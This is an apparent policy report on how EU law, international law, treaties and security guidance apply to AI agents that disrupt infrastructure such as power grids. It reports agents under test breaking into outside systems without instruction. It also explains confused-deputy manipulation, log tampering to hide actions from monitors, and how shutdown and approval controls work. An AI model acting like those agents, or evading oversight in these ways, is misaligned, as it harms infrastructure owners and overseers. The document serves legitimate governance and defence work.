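The resilience directive covers physical and organisational risks to designated critical entities. These entities must assess what could disrupt their service and take proportionate measures to prevent, withstand and recover from disruption. The European Commission (2026) describes proportionate measures as necessary and sufficient without being excessive, which leaves each entity considerable discretion. These duties begin ten months after a government notifies an entity of its designation, so an entity notified in August 2026 has until June 2027.

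The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of products with digital elements, such as software and network equipment. From 11 December 2027 they must design products securely, control access and fix vulnerabilities. They must also minimise the disruption their products cause to services provided by other devices and networks, which might help against agents that overload a system. However, the law may not cover an agent that a company offers purely as an online service.

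All three have faster reporting deadlines than the AI Act.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers the report | First report | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | Serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure | 2 days | In practice from December 2027 |
| NIS2 | Companies in the listed sectors | Significant incident affecting networks or services | 24 hours | Since October 2024, through national law |
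| Resilience directive | Designated critical entities | Actual or potential significant disruption of an essential service | 24 hours | Ten months after notification |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | Exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | 24 hours | Since September 2026 |

Opponents of new AI rules can make a good case from this. An operator that must control access to its breakers has to do so whether the user is an engineer, a conventional program or an agent. NIS2 covers system failures and human error as well as attacks, so a regulator could already object if a grid company gave an agent unnecessary permissions. The resilience directive requires a report on a blackout even if staff restore power within hours. If D is in the EU, C's authorities must also inform D's authorities when the disruption significantly affects essential services there.

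The case is weaker for preventing the blackout. In the grid example, the agent had permission to open the breakers, nobody had compromised the network, and the sensor was wrong. General duties to manage risk cover this in principle, but they do not specify which commands need approval or what must happen when an agent fails. The EU's more detailed rules for electricity focus on attackers. The European Commission's *network code on sector-specific rules for cybersecurity aspects of cross-border electricity flows* (2024) requires a Union-wide risk assessment. Under the *Supporting document risk assessment methodology*, this assessment first identifies the processes that could affect the electricity system's operational security. It then determines the possible consequences of a cyber-attack on the information those processes use, so a mistake by an authorised agent does not fit the method.

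EU law also provides for only limited extra attention to cross-border effects. The European Commission (2025) wants governments to give cross-border risks particular weight when designating critical entities. But the Council of the EU (2022) reserves Commission advisory missions for entities that serve at least six member states, so a grid company with one foreign customer would not qualify.

The larger gap is that NIS2 and the resilience directive cover very little of what a developer should do to keep its agents out of other people's systems, although they cover much of what an operator should do with its own agent. They require the grid company to defend itself against break-ins and report them. They do not require the developer of an intruding agent to contain it unless that developer falls under them for another reason, and even then they mainly protect the developer's own services.

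### Providers and operators outside the Union

The AI Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to deployers in the EU. If C is a member state, the company in A has the provider's duties even if A is outside the EU, in which case it must also appoint an EU representative. The grid company has the deployer's duties even though its agent runs in B. Authorities may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the EU, but they can still keep its product off the market.

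NIS2 may apply to the data centre in B even if the AI Act does not, because it covers data centre and cloud companies that offer services in the EU. Companies with no establishment there must name a representative.

The result changes if D is in the EU but C is not. The Act also covers foreign providers and deployers where the system's output "is used in the Union". In the grid example, the output is a command to a breaker in C. The command causes a blackout in D, but it is hard to describe that as D using the command. The Act would more clearly apply if the agent also controlled equipment at D's end of the line. Otherwise neither the grid company nor the company in A would have duties under the Act for that agent, and NIS2 would not bind a grid company that operates only in C.

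The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a foreign military unit directed an agent against D's grid, D would have to rely on international law, as it would if C refused to explain the blackout.

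## What do existing treaties, general international law and the UN cyber norms require?

Even if none of the four countries in the grid example is in the EU, country D has rights under general international law. The governments of A, B and C must respect D's sovereignty. They probably also have to take reasonable steps once they know that something on their territory threatens D with serious harm. These duties do not bind the companies. No treaty in force in December 2026 has rules written for AI agents. The cybercrime treaties deal with people who break into computers on purpose, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI has too few ratifications to take effect.

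### What states owe one another

Sovereignty means a state has authority over its own territory, including the power lines and servers there. Talita Dias of Partnership on AI explains in Just Security that international law prohibits governments from using AI agents to undermine another state's sovereignty, for instance by causing physical harm. It would therefore prohibit one state's army from sending an agent to wreck a substation in another state.

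The rule against intervention is narrower. It forbids a government from coercing another on matters the other may decide for itself, such as its elections or foreign policy. Blacking out a city to force a country out of an alliance would be intervention, but an accidental blackout would not, because it doesn't coerce anyone. Dias adds that international law protects agents that perform inherently governmental functions, which she says include healthcare and transport. A hospital's scheduling agent could therefore be the target of an unlawful act.

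Both rules limit what a government does itself, while due diligence concerns what it lets others do from its territory. The leading case arose in October 1946, when two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Albania kept a close watch on the channel, so the court concluded that it must have known about the minefield and should have warned the ships.

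This reasoning suits AI agents because the victim has to prove that the government knew of the danger and failed to do what it reasonably could, but not who caused the harm or why. The court held that control over territory is not enough to prove knowledge. But it allowed the victim to rely on circumstantial evidence, since a state can't easily investigate on another state's territory.

Later judgments explain what counts as reasonable. In a 2010 dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill on a shared river, the court held that a government must adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly, including against private companies. In a 2007 case about the genocide at Srebrenica, it explained that such a duty requires effort rather than results, and that more is expected of a state with more influence over those causing the harm. A government would therefore not be responsible merely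 because an AI agent escaped if it supervised its AI companies well, but it might be responsible if it passed a good law and never enforced it.

### Whose act is it?

Due diligence would matter less if D could treat the agent's act as the act of a state. The rules that decide this, called rules of attribution, are in articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as binding custom. A state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as ministries and armed forces, and of bodies that exercise governmental authority under its law. It is responsible for the acts of private people only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if it later adopts their conduct as its own.

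The International Court of Justice requires a high degree of control before it attributes a group's acts to a state. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped rebels in Nicaragua, but that this did not make the rebels' abuses American acts. For that, the United States would have needed effective control of the specific operations.

An uninstructed break-in by a company's agent falls well short of that standard. A licence, a subsidy or a government contract would not have made the attack on Hugging Face an act of the United States. The US government would have had to direct the operation, and not even OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A government also does not become responsible for what agents do by giving companies more freedom to run them, unless it failed in a duty of its own.

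The unsanctioned actions during AISI's tests are different because AISI is a government body. Under the 2001 articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions, so the British government could not defend itself merely by saying that nobody had authorised the actions. However, that rule was written for officials, and there appears to be no judgment on whether it extends to software that departs from its assigned task. Besides attributing the actions to the state, a claimant would have to prove that they breached an international obligation, which would be hard because AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

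### Do these duties apply in cyberspace?

Governments agreed at the UN in 2015 that existing international law applies in cyberspace, but they disagree about what this means in practice. Pawlak and Géry (2024), in *Why the World Needs a New Cyber Treaty for Critical Infrastructure*, see no overall consensus and observe that areas of agreement have become harder to find as more governments publish their positions.

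In 2024 the African Union took a broad view of sovereignty, under which any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on another state's territory is unlawful. The United Kingdom accepts the rule against intervention but not a further rule of sovereignty that specifically restricts cyber operations. Other governments take positions in between, many of which depend on how much damage an operation causes. Governments could therefore disagree about whether a state breaks the law when an AI agent it runs reads files on a foreign server, as OpenAI's agent did on the Medicare portal. Causing a long blackout would be unlawful under most of these views.

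For agents that companies build and run, the dispute over due diligence matters more. France, Germany and the Netherlands consider it a binding duty in cyberspace. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support such a general obligation, and the United Kingdom took a similar position on cyberspace. Dias writes only that international law "arguably" imposes the duty on states that allow companies to develop and deploy agents on their territory. If it does, she argues, the duty covers malfunctions as well as misuse, and harm to foreign companies and individuals as well as to governments.

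Those who doubt the duty point out that governments listed it among voluntary norms, which would have been odd if they already considered it binding. Supporters reply that the UN reports on those norms expressly leave existing obligations unchanged. They also argue that a general rule does not need fresh consent for each new technology, just as the Corfu Channel judgment applies to oil tankers without a separate decision. Supporters seem to have the better legal argument for harm as serious as a blackout. But a practical problem is that the government with the most agent developers on its territory has disputed the duty, and no international court has ruled on how it applies to cyber operations.

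### The UN cyber norms

In 2015 a group of government experts proposed eleven voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour in the use of information and communications technologies, and the UN General Assembly called on all states to follow them. They do not mention AI, but Dias applies them to agents that act online. Four are particularly relevant to infrastructure:

- a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity, contrary to its international obligations, that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public
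- it should take appropriate measures to protect its own critical infrastructure
- it should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to reduce malicious activity coming from its own territory
- it should not knowingly allow its territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts that rely on these technologies

Pawlak and Géry conclude that the UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure offers less protection than general international law, because it covers only operations that have certain effects and are already unlawful. If a government uses an AI agent to spy on a foreign grid and the agent trips a breaker by mistake, the norm does not apply because the damage was not intentional, but the government may still have violated the other state's sovereignty.

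The norm on the use of territory covers internationally wrongful acts, and under the 2001 articles an act is internationally wrongful only if it counts as the act of a state. A break-in by a private company's agent usually does not, so on a literal reading the host government could ignore it without departing from the norm. The Corfu Channel judgment does not have this gap because it refers to acts that violate other states' rights, whoever commits them.

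Requests for help are probably more useful after a break-in by an agent. The victim's government has to prove only that malicious activity against its infrastructure is coming from the other state's territory, not that a state was behind it. Whether an agent that nobody instructed is "malicious" is debatable, and a government asked for help could answer that the agent was only trying to pass a test, as METR found at Hugging Face. This would be a poor reason to refuse, since the norm exists to stop the harm and the victim may know nothing about the agent's purpose.

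In July 2025 a UN working group open to all member states reaffirmed the norms in its final report, adopted by consensus. The report also provided for a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which took over in 2026. It has regular plenary meetings and smaller thematic groups, where governments could discuss how the norms apply to AI agents. The Mechanism also decides by consensus, so a single government can block a new norm. It has no power to investigate an incident or decide who caused it.

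### What can a government know about an agent?

Both the Corfu Channel judgment and the norm on the use of territory depend on what the government knew. An agent's written reasoning does not count as government knowledge, because nobody inside or outside government knows of it until someone reads the transcripts.

A company's knowledge does not automatically count as the government's either. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew of the break-in for weeks before it told Services Australia. If no American official knew during that time, the United States did not knowingly allow anything. A government that asks its AI companies few questions is therefore less exposed to legal responsibility than one that asks many. If companies had a legal duty to report such incidents to their own government, it could no longer plead ignorance once it received a report.

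In 2021, UN experts interpreted the norm on the use of territory to mean that a government should take reasonable and feasible steps to deal with a wrongful act from its territory once it becomes aware of the act or is notified of it in good faith. They did not expect governments to monitor all online activity, and they cautioned that a notification does not prove the notified state responsible. This approach works reasonably well for an attack that lasts for weeks, but less well for a break-in that spreads within hours, as at Hugging Face. A faulty command to a breaker takes effect before anyone can write a notification.

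After the disclosures of summer 2026, a government with AI developers on its territory could hardly claim not to know that agents under test can break out. Whether such general knowledge is enough to make a state responsible is unsettled. Albania's responsibility depended on its knowledge of one particular minefield, not of the dangers of mines in general. The pulp mill case is a better precedent for general risks, because it requires states to assess and supervise hazardous industrial activities before anything goes wrong. But that line of cases developed around pollution and other physical harm to the environment, and governments have not agreed to extend it to software.

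### The cybercrime treaties

Cybercrime treaties require governments to criminalise certain conduct under national law and to help one another investigate it. The most established is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which has about 80 parties, including the United States. Its offences include accessing a computer system without right, damaging or altering data, and seriously hindering a system's operation. An attack on a grid company's computers would usually involve at least one of these offences, although the convention has no separate offence for critical infrastructure.

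Each offence requires a person to have acted intentionally. The people who ran the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic intended their agents to break into test targets, which they had the right to do, but not into anyone else's systems. The convention leaves the exact meaning of "intentionally" to national law, and in some countries a person acts intentionally if they foresee a result as possible and accept it. An employee who knew an agent was inside someone else's network and deliberately let it continue would be at greater risk of prosecution. Even then, some legal systems would distinguish between breaking in and failing to stop a break-in.

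The Budapest Convention's rules on corporate liability do not close this gap. A company must be liable if poor supervision by one of its managers made it possible for a human under its authority to commit an offence for its benefit. The provision does not apply if the company failed to supervise an AI agent and no person committed an offence.

The ban on hacking tools would rarely apply to a general-purpose agent that can also break into computers. It covers only programs designed or adapted primarily for committing these offences, and only where the person who makes or sells them intends them to be used that way. Authorised security testing is exempt.

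The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, contains very similar offences with the same requirement of intent. It also allows but does not require governments to treat an effect on critical information infrastructure as an aggravating circumstance. More than 70 states signed it at or soon after a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not sign there. The convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. An earlier UN convention on organised crime needed the same number and took almost three years to reach it, so the new one was probably not yet in force in December 2026.

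Pawlak and Géry point to two more specialised treaties that deal with infrastructure directly. The African Union's Malabo Convention of 2014 calls on its parties to designate and protect critical information infrastructure. Like the corresponding UN norm, it concerns what governments do to protect their own systems. The Beijing Convention of 2010 makes it a crime to attack air navigation facilities, including by cyber means. It also requires a person to have acted intentionally, so it would not cover an agent that disabled an airport's radar by accident.

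### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the EU, opened its framework convention on AI for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention applies to activities in the life cycle of an AI system, from design to retirement, that have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) states that the convention is not meant to regulate AI technology as such.

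The convention's definition of an AI system is close to the AI Act's, so it includes agents that operate circuit breakers. Since human rights law protects life and health, the convention could apply to an agent that might cause a long blackout, although it does not appear to have been written with power grids in mind. The examples in its explanatory report mostly concern decisions about people in areas such as welfare benefits, recruitment and policing.

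#### Public and private actors

Governments must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. The explanatory report includes companies under contract to a public authority and "other private provision of public services" among these private actors. The convention would therefore probably cover a municipal electricity company and a private company that runs a public grid under a government contract. It is less clear whether a private company with an ordinary licence acts on the government's behalf.

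For all other private actors, including most AI developers, a government only has to "address risks and impacts" in line with the convention's purpose. It can apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or take other appropriate measures, and it must declare which it has chosen. According to the explanatory report, the other measures can be voluntary. A government could therefore meet this binding obligation by encouraging companies to follow a code of conduct.

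The declarations made so far differ on how the convention will apply to private actors. Norway declares that it will apply the principles and obligations to them, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures without specifying them. The EU will use the AI Act to apply the obligations to private actors that place AI systems on its market, make them available there or use them there. The convention therefore adds little to the Act for private companies in the EU, and is subject to the same uncertainty about internal testing and the same delay until December 2027.

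#### Security, defence and research

The convention does not cover national defence. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although these must still comply with human rights law. The explanatory report states that this second exemption applies whoever carries out the activity. That could matter a great deal for infrastructure, because many governments consider protecting the power grid a matter of national security. A government might argue that an agent a private grid company uses to detect intruders is exempt. That argument would be harder to make for an agent that balances load, because the exemption covers only activities related to national security, even if the same system can also serve other purposes.

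The convention also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless they are tested in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption fits the break-ins of 2026 better than the AI Act's research exemption, which depends mainly on whether a model is on the market. A test that can reach hospital records or a power grid could fall under the convention even if the company never plans to sell the model.

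How much better depends on what counts as potential. If a sandbox that could fail is enough, nearly every test of a highly capable agent would count, and the exemption would mean little. If the tester has to plan contact with real systems, the exemption would cover the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, which were supposed to be isolated. A sensible middle standard would be whether a competent tester would have noticed the open connection. In any case, the developers in these incidents were private companies, so a government could still respond with voluntary measures.

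#### Risk management and bans

Article 16, the most detailed relevant provision, requires each government to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must apply repeatedly throughout a system's life and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must require testing before first use and again after significant modification. Giving a read-only agent control of breakers would probably count as such a modification, as under the AI Act. Article 16 does not require a stop button, a limit on permissions or a fallback state.

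The article's fourth paragraph requires each government to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other appropriate measures for "certain uses" of AI that the government itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It does not require a ban, so a government that considered banning agents from high-voltage switching and decided against it would have complied.

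The word "uses" creates a further problem. The academic article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* notes that, under the general law of treaties, a treaty's terms take their ordinary meaning. In ordinary language, a person uses a system, and nobody is using an agent to break into a substation if it does so without instructions. A government could get around this by defining the use more broadly, for example as running a highly capable agent with an open network connection. It could also ban the system's behaviour itself under its own law, because the convention allows stronger protection than it requires.

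Other provisions are weaker still. The article on reliability calls on governments to promote it "as appropriate" through measures that "could include" security requirements. States must ensure access to effective remedies for human rights violations by AI systems, but only to the extent that their other international obligations already require them.

#### Supervision

A Conference of the Parties would follow up on the convention. It can make recommendations, consider amendments and help settle disputes amicably. Governments must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. Each must also set up or designate an independent national body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance. The Conference cannot inspect companies or impose fines, so effective supervision would depend on these national bodies.

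The convention's duty to share information is more promising. Governments must, as appropriate, exchange relevant information about AI that may significantly affect human rights, including risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector. The research exemption does not affect this duty, so a government that learned of a serious break-in during testing could be expected to tell the other parties, even if the rest of the convention did not apply to the test. But the information goes to governments, not to the owner of the affected system, and the convention sets no deadline.

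#### Signatures and ratifications

The convention had 21 signatories after Albania signed on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). They include the EU and five countries outside the Council of Europe: the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. China has not signed. The convention binds a signatory only once that signatory has ratified it and the convention has entered into force.

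Five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, must ratify the convention before it can enter into force. It then does so on the first day of the month after a further three months. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 but does not count towards the three because it is not a member state. It was still the only signatory to have ratified in a copy of the treaty database from 23 October. Even if four more had ratified the next day, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027. It therefore had no binding force as a treaty in December 2026, although the AI Act applies in the EU regardless.

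### The grid example between states

The table shows how each body of law applies to the blackout in D and to its two variants, one in which an attacker opens the breakers in C and one in which an agent opens them without being instructed to. It assumes that the countries involved have joined the treaties.

| Body of law | Faulty sensor misleads C's own agent | Attacker directs an agent at C's breakers | Agent from A opens C's breakers on its own |
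|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Not to C, unless the grid company is a state organ, exercises governmental authority in running the grid or acts under government control | To the state behind the attacker, if there is one | Not to A, unless a government body ran the agent |
| Due diligence, if it applies to software | C, if it knew of the danger and did nothing | The state whose territory the attacker uses, once it knows | A, and perhaps B if the agent runs there, once they know |
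| UN norms | C should protect its grid | States should not support the attack, and should respond to requests for help | A should respond to requests for help, if the activity counts as malicious |
| Cybercrime treaties | No offence, because the agent had permission | Offence by the attacker | Probably no offence, because nobody intended the access |
| Council of Europe convention, once in force | C must manage the risk, strictly if the grid company acts on its behalf | The attacker's state must address the risk, with exemptions for security and defence | A must address the risk, unless the research exemption applies |

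D's best claim in the sensor case would be against C for lack of due diligence. D would have to show more than a mistake by the agent. If C's energy regulator had already received a report of a similar false reading and had not required the grid company to limit the agent's permissions, D would have a reasonable case. If this was the first such failure, C could answer that it had no reason to expect one. D would also need an international court with jurisdiction over C, and C may never have accepted any court's jurisdiction.

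Human rights treaties could provide another basis. Dias explains that they require governments to protect people within their borders, and "arguably" beyond them, from harm by private actors. But the patients who lost power live in D, and courts have been reluctant to hold a state responsible under these treaties for people outside its territory and control.

The cybercrime treaties could still help D obtain evidence. The Budapest Convention allows governments to request electronic evidence of any crime, not only computer crimes. If someone died in the blackout and D opened a negligent homicide investigation, D could ask B to preserve the agent's logs and hand them over. B might refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law. The UN convention will be narrower. Apart from the offences it defines, it requires cooperation only on serious crimes, meaning those with a maximum sentence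 of at least four years.

D may want to stop the agent by breaking into the grid company's systems in C or the data centre in B, but this could violate that state's sovereignty. After the explosions in the Corfu Channel, the British navy swept the minefield without Albania's permission, and the court found that this violated Albanian sovereignty. The law on state responsibility allows countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make another state comply with its obligations. D could take them against C or B only if that state had breached a duty, and B may not have breached any.

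The plea of necessity does not require a breach by the other state. D could rely on it if breaking in were the only way to protect an essential interest, such as its electricity supply, from grave and imminent danger, and did not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. Switching off the servers in B might fail this test because the agent also balances C's load, so C could lose power too.

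## What does technical guidance say about limiting an agent in an infrastructure network?

National cybersecurity agencies have published detailed guidance on permissions, approvals, logs and shutdown. It is not binding, but it is the most practical advice for a grid company that wants to limit its agent before the EU's high-risk rules apply. Taken literally, it would also have kept the agent in the grid example away from the breakers on the link to D.

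### Guidance for companies that use agents

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can present invented information as fact. It also advises infrastructure operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. It reports that simpler predictive models are currently used close to the equipment, while language models are typically used in business networks, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

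The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which excludes disconnecting a neighbouring country's electricity. Its more detailed controls matter most for companies that use agents for riskier or more sensitive tasks than the agencies advise.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises businesses in general on assessing risk, keeping people accountable, technical safeguards and transparency towards users. It applies to every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. A grid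 company that ignored the framework would break no rule, but it could still be liable for a blackout under ordinary law.

### Control incidents and the October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test agents. The agencies use the term "super intelligence" for AI because a recent executive order told federal bodies to do so, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

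The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise policies, controls or security measures. These are measures that the operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Both can happen during development, testing or use, and an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

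A control incident differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident because the AI system is the source of the harm rather than the target, and the harm need not involve hacking. One of the agencies' examples is an agent that manipulates "physical actuators", the devices that move equipment, in unauthorized ways.

The break-in at the Medicare portal fits this definition well. The blackout in the grid example does not, because the agent had permission to open the breakers and relied on a faulty sensor. If an attacker had hidden instructions in the data the agent read, the blackout still would not be a control incident, since the agencies treat such actions as instructed. The distinction helps investigators, who need to know whether to look for an intruder, but it is less useful in a control room, where staff have to stop the agent before anyone can know why it acted.

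Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that an agent can have permission to use a tool without its task authorising every use of that tool. Suppose the grid agent is allowed to open breakers to relieve overloads, but opens one to test an idea of its own. Whether this is a control incident depends on the limits the grid company set. The agencies accept implicit as well as explicit limits, but they advise operators to state the task's scope clearly in the agent's instructions.

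The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they "may also apply" to deployers. CISA describes the main concern as "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Most of the documented break-ins of 2026 happened before deployment. The practices create no new legal duty to report.

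Technical guidance could gain legal weight indirectly. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* predicts that it will become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its agents reasonably. If so, a court could ask why a developer had ignored it.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Under the practices, companies should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through, and set up a channel for reports from outsiders. But victims cannot compel companies to do either. If the Medicare case happened again, Services Australia would still depend on the developer's goodwill.

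### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. The grid agent could read sensors across the network and adjust supply within fixed limits, but have no credentials for the breakers on the link to D. If it then misread an overload on that link, it could not operate the breakers in response.

However, an agent's permissions tend to grow. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to avoid friction and never reviews its permissions after deployment. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. Something similar could happen at a grid company if engineers gave an agent extra access during a storm and forgot to withdraw it.

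In the same guidance, the agencies warn of the "confused deputy", a trusted agent that someone with few permissions manipulates into acting for them. For example, a contractor who is only allowed to file maintenance requests could word one so that the agent opens a breaker. To prevent this, the agencies recommend checking authorisation at each privileged action instead of once at start-up. They would also prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

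NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. A written limit on access therefore does little if working credentials are available elsewhere in the network, as they were at Hugging Face. Least privilege also cannot prevent a bad decision within the agent's permissions. If the grid company decides that the agent needs access to the breakers on the link to D, another control has to detect the false overload.

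### Separation from safety systems

Power grids have protective devices that work without AI, such as relays that open a breaker when the current on a line gets too high. Separation means the agent cannot change these devices' settings or switch them off. If the agent overlooked an overload, the relay would still disconnect the line. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, which covers the use of non-AI safety functions for equipment that an AI controls.

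The relay would not have saved D's supply, though, because it protects the line and would itself open the breaker in an overload. If it took its reading from the same faulty sensor, it could make the same mistake as the agent. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors. A reading from D's end of the line might have shown that there was no overload.

CISA and its partners also want to separate the networks. They prefer designs in which operational technology sends data to the AI system but the AI system has no standing connection back, so an attacker who took over the AI would have no direct path to the controllers. This works for an agent that forecasts demand or plans maintenance. An agent that balances load has to send commands, so the grid company must allow a connection that this design is meant to avoid.

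### Approval for high-consequence actions

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents not take high-impact actions without prior human approval. People, not the agent, should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, then decide which ones need approval. In the grid example, the agent would propose opening the link to D, and an engineer could check a second sensor or call the control room in D before approving it.

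Approval can easily become routine. Fintech News Singapore reports that IMDA warns of automation bias, in which people trust a system too much because it has worked reliably before. If the agent's last 500 proposals were correct, the engineer may approve the next one without checking it. False alarms make this worse because they distract staff, as CISA notes. Staff who rarely switch equipment themselves may also lose the skill they need to judge a proposal.

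The engineer also needs information that the agent did not supply. If the approval screen shows only the false reading, even a careful engineer will reach the same wrong conclusion as the agent. A grid company can reduce these problems by requesting approval rarely, showing independent measurements and having staff practise manual operation, but some actions happen too fast for anyone to approve them.

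### Bounded autonomy

Sharma and Pursiainen try to determine which kind of oversight each task needs. They use "bounded autonomy" to mean that an AI system acts on its own only within limits that people have set and that depend on the task. The table applies their four modes of oversight to the grid example.

| Mode | What people do | Typical use | In the grid example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Set safety limits and fallbacks in advance, with no routine role afterwards | Stabilising equipment faster than people can react | Balancing load within fixed limits |
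| Human on the loop | Watch, and interrupt or take over if necessary | Predictive maintenance and steady operation | Scheduling repairs while an engineer watches |
| Human in the loop | Approve each action before it happens | Restoring service and reconfiguring the network | Opening or closing the link to D |
| Human in command | Set goals, limits and the point at which a decision moves up to them | Crises, large failures and cyberattacks | Deciding who gets power first after the blackout |

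The difference between having a human on the loop and in the loop matters most. A supervisor on the loop has to notice a mistake and intervene, while a supervisor in the loop must approve an action before it happens. The modes can run side by side, and a system may need to switch between them as conditions change.

In the grid example, the scheme fully automates the prevention of cascading electrical failures but requires approval for reconfiguring the network. Opening the breakers on an overloaded link is arguably both, so it is unclear whether that step needs approval. A sensible solution would be to leave the split-second reaction to conventional relays and require approval for everything the agent proposes, but the grid company has to make that choice itself.

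The evidence for the scheme is limited. Sharma and Pursiainen derive it from earlier literature, the AI Act, ISO documents and research on crisis management. They do not test it in a trial where control-room staff handle the same fault under different modes. Research on crises also suggests caution about the human role, because stress and information overload impair judgement just when an unfamiliar situation exceeds what the AI can handle. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore call for simulation-based training and exercises. Switching modes during a crisis is also risky because the person who takes over may not have been following events.

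### Agent identity

If the grid agent sends commands through an engineer's account, investigators cannot easily tell whether the agent or the engineer opened the breaker. CISA therefore recommends that logs identify AI systems separately from people and ordinary machines. The Australian Signals Directorate goes further and recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic keys, listing it in a registry and denying access to unlisted agents. It also recommends signing commands cryptographically.

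This control is particularly useful against an agent that enters from outside the network. If an agent from a test in A reached the grid company's network, the controllers in C would reject its commands because they would not recognise its key.

The protection fails if the intruder steals a valid key, and the resulting logs look legitimate, which can delay detection. If agents create other agents, the grid company may not know how many are running or whose permissions they use. The agencies recommend regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are actually active. Many plants also rely on old devices with little computing capacity, and some may be unable to check a signature. A valid identity also doesn't prove that an agent's decision is sound, since the grid company had authorised the agent that cut off D.

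### Tamper-resistant logs

The October practices call for time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's actions, tool use and written reasoning, according to National Law Review. Agents must not be able to interfere with the logs or the monitoring, because an agent could otherwise hide its actions from a monitor that relies on those logs.

An agent can destroy evidence without being deceptive. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical cases, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding every deletion request until a person has reviewed it.

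Complete logs can still be hard to use. Long chains of reasoning produce huge, repetitive files, and some tools work outside the area that the company monitors. An agent's explanation of its own conduct is also weak evidence, and Eurasia Review argues that it cannot replace tool logs, network records and accounts from the people affected. In the grid example, the agent's log would contain a convincing explanation that it opened the breakers because of an overload. Only the sensor's records, or measurements from elsewhere on the line, would show that there was no overload.

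### Interruption and the fallback state

NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to build mechanisms that can rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent. They also recommend automatically shutting down the affected agents, pausing similar ones and revoking any credentials they obtained. The shutdown policy should cover monitoring failures too, so that an agent does not keep running unmonitored.

This advice makes sense for a sandbox, where an abrupt stop does little more than ruin an experiment. In a power grid, stopping the agent can itself be dangerous, because supply and demand may diverge within seconds if nothing else takes over balancing them. Stopping the agent partway through a series of switching operations may also leave the network in a state that nobody planned.

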